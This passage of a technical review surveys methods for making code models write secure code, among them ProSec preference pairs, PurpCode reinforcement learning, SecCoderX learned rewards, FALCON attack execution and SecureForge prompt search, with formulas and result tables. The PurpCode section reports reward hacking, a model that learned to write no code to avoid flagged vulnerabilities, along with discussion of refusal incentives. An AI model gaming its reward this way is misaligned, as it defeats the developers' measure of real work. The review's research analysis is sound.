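The researchers then trained four pretrained models and tested them on CWEval. The share of answers that both worked and were secure rose from 8.9% to 22.9% for CodeLlama-7B and from 12.5% to 18.3% for Mistral-7B, but barely changed for CodeGen2-7B (7.4% to 7.5%). Some of the gain probably came from learning to follow instructions, but that can't explain all of it, because SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama was also instruction-tuned and scored only 7.1%.

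In a second version of the method, the generators first wrote a vulnerable program and then fixed it, and the target model trained on both programs. With training sets of equal size, neither version consistently produced a more secure model. Flawed code from another model therefore adds little, perhaps because the target model wouldn't have made those mistakes.

### Preferring the model's own fix

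ProSec uses the target model's own mistakes. When the static analyser flags an answer to one of the generated prompts, Xu and colleagues show the target model its code and the analyser's report, and ask for a corrected version. This often works because a model can fix a weakness that has been pointed out, even one it wouldn't have avoided unprompted. The analyser checks several attempts, and the researchers pair each clean one with a flawed original.

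Pairing the flawed code with another answer that the analyser didn't flag would be simpler, but that answer may avoid the weakness by not doing the job. If asked for a program that lists the files in a folder, the model might write one that always lists the same folder. The analyser would find nothing wrong, but the program doesn't show how to handle a folder name that a user types in.

Preference training then teaches the model to favour the fixed version. Xu and colleagues mainly used a method called SimPO, which minimises

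L = −E[log σ(β × a(fixed) − β × a(flawed) − γ)]

where a(y) = log π(y | x) / |y|

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens, so a(y) is the average log-probability per token. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The loss is small when the fixed code's average log-probability is well above the flawed code's. β scales the difference between the two averages, and γ sets how large that difference should be. Dividing by length matters because fixes often add lines, and a longer text usually has a lower total probability.

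The researchers used β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5. If the fixed code starts with an average of −0.5 and the flawed code with an average of −0.4, the loss is 1.07. If training changes these averages to −0.4 and −0.9, the loss falls to 0.58.

The table compares ProSec's data with SafeCoder's examples when both are used in the same kind of preference training. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show the share of ordinary programming problems in several languages that the model solved.

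| Model and training data | Vulnerable code | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no security training | 50.6 | 32.4 | 40.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder's data | 44.7 | 28.9 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, ProSec's data | 33.5 | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B, no security training | 52.0 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder's data | 40.3 | 27.8 | 35.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec's data | 26.0 | 29.0 | 39.9 |

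ProSec's dataset is about seven times as large as SafeCoder's, but size explains only part of its lead. In a smaller test, Phi-3-mini wrote vulnerable code 40.8% of the time before training on either dataset. SafeCoder's data lowered the rate to 33.1%, an equally large sample of ProSec's data lowered it to 28.9%, and all of ProSec's data lowered it to 25.0%.

Three other small models improved less, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Phi-4-mini's rate fell from 52.6% to 45.4%, almost entirely because of improvements in C and C++. Its Python rate barely changed, from 35.2% to 34.6%. The researchers appear to have used the same analyser to choose the training pairs and to grade the test, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding patterns that this analyser detects.

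### Companion data on ordinary tasks

Training only on security fixes can make a model apply them everywhere. In the guest-book example, the safe program calls `html.escape` on each message before putting it on a web page. A model that learns to favour this call too strongly may also use it in a program that prints messages to a terminal, where "I <3 this" would come out as "I &amp;lt;3 this".

ProSec therefore adds pairs with the preference reversed. In each, the prompt is the ordinary task that the generator turned into the risky one, the preferred answer is the model's normal code, and the rejected answer is the security fix. The model learns to use the fix only where the task calls for it.

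To choose the most useful companion pairs, the researchers first trained the model on the security pairs alone and saved a copy every 100 steps. They then looked for ordinary answers that became less probable as the related fix became more probable, since these were the answers that security training was damaging. The next table shows what happened to Phi-3-mini with different amounts of companion data, again on a smaller test set:

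| Share of companion data used | Vulnerable code (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No security training | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| 30% | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| 70% | 25.6 | 45.1 |

The version that wrote vulnerable code least often had lost nearly two-thirds of its coding ability. Its programs probably contained few weaknesses because many did very little. Choosing the pairs by the method above also improved security. With a random 70% of the companion data instead, the model wrote vulnerable code 30.9% of the time and solved 47.3% of the problems.

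### Rewarding secure answers

Preference pairs are fixed before training starts, so they show the original model's mistakes but not the ones it makes later. Reinforcement learning can correct the later mistakes too, because a checker scores new answers throughout training. PurpCode, which Liu and colleagues built for Python, prepares the model for reinforcement learning with a stage called rule learning.

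In that first stage, the model answers prompts that include the relevant security rules and writes out its reasoning. For a program that loads a YAML file (a common format for settings), it might cite the rule on checking input and choose `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`. The researchers keep the answers that pass the checks and train the model on them without the specific rules in the prompt, so it has to recall them. When they tried reinforcement learning without this stage, the model couldn't produce good enough reasoning to learn from.

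In the second stage, the model answers each prompt several times, and the training method, GRPO, compares the answers with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative advantage. At first, the reward was 1 for an answer that passed every check and 0 for any other. The model then learned to write no code, since an answer without code contains no vulnerability. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted.

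Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that only secure code earned 1. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because some requests should be refused, and insecure code still earned 0. Suppose the model answers a prompt with one secure program, one refusal and two insecure programs. The old rule would have given the secure program and the refusal the same advantage, +1. The new rule gives the secure program +1.21 and the refusal +0.77.

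This doesn't fully remove the incentive to refuse. If a model's code is secure less than 80% of the time, a refusal still earns more on average than an attempt. The 14-billion-parameter model used for comparison started at 64.9% on CyberSecEval. The other training tasks probably kept this from becoming a problem. About 57,000 of the roughly 143,000 prompts in this stage were coding problems with tests or harmless security questions, for which a refusal earned nothing. These prompts serve much the same purpose as ProSec's companion data.

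### PurpCode, ProSec and SafeCoder on one model

Liu and colleagues applied all three methods to Qwen2.5-14B. All figures are percentages, and higher is better in every row:

| Test | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CodeLMSec, secure | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
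| CWEval in Python, working and secure | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
| Safe responses to requests for help with attacks | 99.1 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MBPP+ | 68.5 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

The model trained with SafeCoder scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, but it answered only 26.3% of harmless security requests and became much worse at ordinary programming. Some of that damage may come from retraining a well-tuned 2024 model on older and simpler data, so SafeCoder might do less harm to the kind of model it was designed for.

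PurpCode avoided the refusals and kept most of the model's coding ability. CodeLMSec checks code with CodeQL, while PurpCode trained with CodeGuru, so the model can't have reached 98.4% just by learning which flaws CodeGuru misses. But its score for code that both works and is secure rose by only four points. All the published scores on that test are multiples of 4%, which suggests it has 25 tasks, in which case PurpCode gained one, ProSec gained two and SafeCoder lost seven. The test is too small to rank PurpCode against ProSec.

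ProSec also had a side effect, making the model more willing to help with cyberattacks. The share of safe responses fell from 99.1% to 82.5%. The preferred answer in every training pair contains code, which may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Anyone who trains a model on security fixes should therefore test for too few refusals as well as too many.

### A learned vulnerability reward

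Analysers are slow, cover a limited set of weaknesses and often can't handle an isolated function. For SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check the code instead, using existing vulnerability datasets and GPT-4.1's explanations of them. Each prompt was built around one weakness, so the model is given the number of that weakness to look for. Across four test sets, it found 81.2% of the vulnerable code, but about four in ten of its alarms were false. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse.

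Few of the generated prompts have unit tests, so the researchers needed another way to stop the model from breaking its programs. They compare each new answer with the one the model gave before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 if the code is properly marked as code, and security is 2 if the checker finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond that. Similarity, from 0 to 1, compares the structure of the two programs. Some invented answers show the effect:

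| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Secure, about as long as before, similarity 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, about as long as before | 2 |
| Empty code block | −3 |
| Secure but twice as long, similarity 0.5 | −5 |

An empty answer scores below an insecure one, so a model can't exploit this reward by leaving the answer empty, as it could with PurpCode's first reward. But the formula also lowers the score of a good fix that needs many more lines, and lowers it further if the fix keeps the original structure. If the original program didn't work, staying close to it preserves the fault.

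Wu and colleagues compared the three methods using the average functionality score with every insecure answer counted as zero, over CyberSecEval and CWEval:

| Model | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 35.8 |

Only SecCoderX improved on the untrained models, though by just 2 to 3.5 points. Parts of the reward may not be needed. Removing the similarity term lowered functionality by 5.6 points but raised security by 2.0 and slightly raised the combined score.

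These results contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that ProSec doesn't harm coding ability. One reason is that Xu and colleagues measured ability on ordinary problems, whereas Wu and colleagues also checked whether the security-related programs worked. CodeLlama's HumanEval+ score stayed at 26.0% after ProSec training, but its functionality score on CyberSecEval fell from 36.3% to 13.9%. Its answers also became less varied, and with ten attempts per problem it solved 34.8% of HumanEval+, down from 57.3%.

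That doesn't explain everything, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 79.9% to 59.5% on HumanEval+ itself, while Liu and colleagues saw a small gain with the 14B model. Wu and colleagues had to reproduce ProSec's training for the 7B model, so differences in set-up may have contributed. Some of the figures in Xu and colleagues' paper also look wrong. Xu and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved only 10.6% of HumanEval in Python, while Wu and colleagues measured 75.0% on the harder HumanEval+. A builder who uses ProSec on a small model should check that the model's code still works on security-related tasks.

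### Running attacks during training

Analysers and learned checkers judge code by reading it. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, published in October, tested a reward based on running it. Their system, FALCON, works in three steps:

1. A language model writes a script that calls the program with hostile input. It doesn't have to predict the correct result.
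2. A program discards scripts that fake a successful attack, for example by carrying out the dangerous operation themselves.
3. A sandbox runs the remaining scripts, and 21 fixed rules search the record for signs that an attack succeeded.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with rewards that gave equal weight to unit tests and security, and changed only the security part. The table shows the percentage of working, secure programs on tests that played no part in training:

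| Security reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| Learned checker | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| Analyser and learned checker | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and analyser | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and learned checker | 52.0 | 77.3 |

Every model's training reward kept rising, but with only the analyser or only the learned checker, the 3B model eventually got worse on the separate tests, a decline that wasn't visible from the reward. This learned checker differs from SecCoderX's, so the result doesn't show that SecCoderX has the same problem, but it is a good reason to look for it.

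During FALCON's training, a program loses its security reward only if one of the fixed rules detects an attack, so weaknesses that no rule covers are not penalized. Le and colleagues also reused attack scripts prepared in advance, and a model might learn to resist only those scripts.

Even an accurate reward gives little guidance on what to change. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) points out that one score for a whole program doesn't identify which token caused the weakness. If a C program uses the unsafe function `strcpy`, training also lowers the probability of the sound lines around it. The paper's method therefore gives feedback at the specific points where a secure and an insecure program diverge.

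### Changing the system prompt

All these methods need access to the model's parameters. SecureForge needs only its answers. Einstein and colleagues use their failing prompts to improve the system prompt with a search method called GEPA:

1. The target model answers a few of the prompts under the current system prompt.
2. Semgrep checks the code and reports each weakness with its line number.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the failures and writes a new version of the system prompt.
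4. GEPA keeps versions that do well on different prompts, combines some of them and repeats the process.

The final prompt reduced weaknesses by up to 48%, and the programs passed about as many functional tests as before. The 48% figure is a relative reduction for the model that improved most, so a rate of 20% would fall to 10.4%. The test tasks came from different MITRE examples than the prompts used in the search. Code injection and missing authentication were exceptions to the improvement. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication needs design decisions that can't be seen in a single file.

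Semgrep both guided the search and graded the result, so an independent checker might find a smaller improvement. A caption in the paper also says that the rate before the search came from the prompts that exposed failures, and the rate afterwards came from new scenarios. If the two sets of tasks differed, some of the drop could come from how the researchers selected the first set.

Telling a model to write secure code takes far fewer resources, but results vary across studies. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that security-aware prompts cut vulnerability rates by 37% for the small Qwen3-4B and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts helped least when the requested function conflicted with security. By contrast, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a study of five models and four languages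 in which prompting changed the kinds of weakness but didn't significantly reduce their number.

Advice about the particular task may work better than a general reminder. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Gai had one model list the risks in a task before another wrote the code. On one test set, the average share of safe code rose from 33.9% with a general security prompt to 91.2% with this method. This suggests that models can often use the secure method but don't do so unprompted, which would also explain why ProSec's target models can fix their own code. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), however, giving four open models relevant CWE records made their code more secure but less often correct.

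### Results beyond the generated prompts

SecureForge provides the best evidence that a correction carries over to real use. On the 203 tasks from recorded coding sessions, which were not used in the search, the optimised prompts raised the share of code that worked and had no Semgrep findings by up to 13.5%. The strongest GPT models gained most. Einstein and colleagues warn that a prompt written for one model may not help another, so a user of a small code model would have to repeat the search.

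PurpCode's training also helped, to some extent, with languages and kinds of input it hadn't covered. The secure-coding training used only Python, but the 32-billion-parameter model improved in every other language tested. The 14-billion-parameter model trained only on single requests, yet full training raised its share of secure answers from 47.9% to 79.3% on conversations that university teams had written to break the 8-billion-parameter version.

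Methods for correcting a model should also be compared with asking it for several programs and keeping the best. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) made this comparison for 66 code-improvement techniques on Gemma 4 31B, giving both approaches the same amount of computation. By central estimate, 51 techniques beat a single answer on their main goal, but only one clearly beat choosing among several, and chance alone would produce about that many. Security techniques reduced analyser warnings far more often than they increased the amount of code that was both working and secure.

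Training may still be worthwhile for a small code model because it happens once, while extra answers take more compute on every request. In ProSec's results, Phi-3-mini without any training needed up to five rounds of checking and repair per request to get vulnerable code down to 26.3%. After training, it reached 25.0% in one answer. Ten rounds of repair without training brought the figure down to 19.4%, so repair works better for a user who can wait.

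Repair also depends on a good checker. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its programs for five rounds with different kinds of feedback. When the feedback came from a language model judging the source code, the share of programs rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that was both working and secure on separate tests didn't rise. Feedback from FALCON raised that share by 25 points.

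Large software projects remain much harder. When Le and colleagues used FALCON with coding agents on 186 tasks in such projects, the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that met the security standard rose only from 20.3% to 25.3%. They used FALCON for repair in that test, and didn't try whole projects with the small models trained using its reward. ProSec and SecCoderX have results only for short, separate programs, so it isn't known whether their gains hold when a model has to change existing code over many steps.
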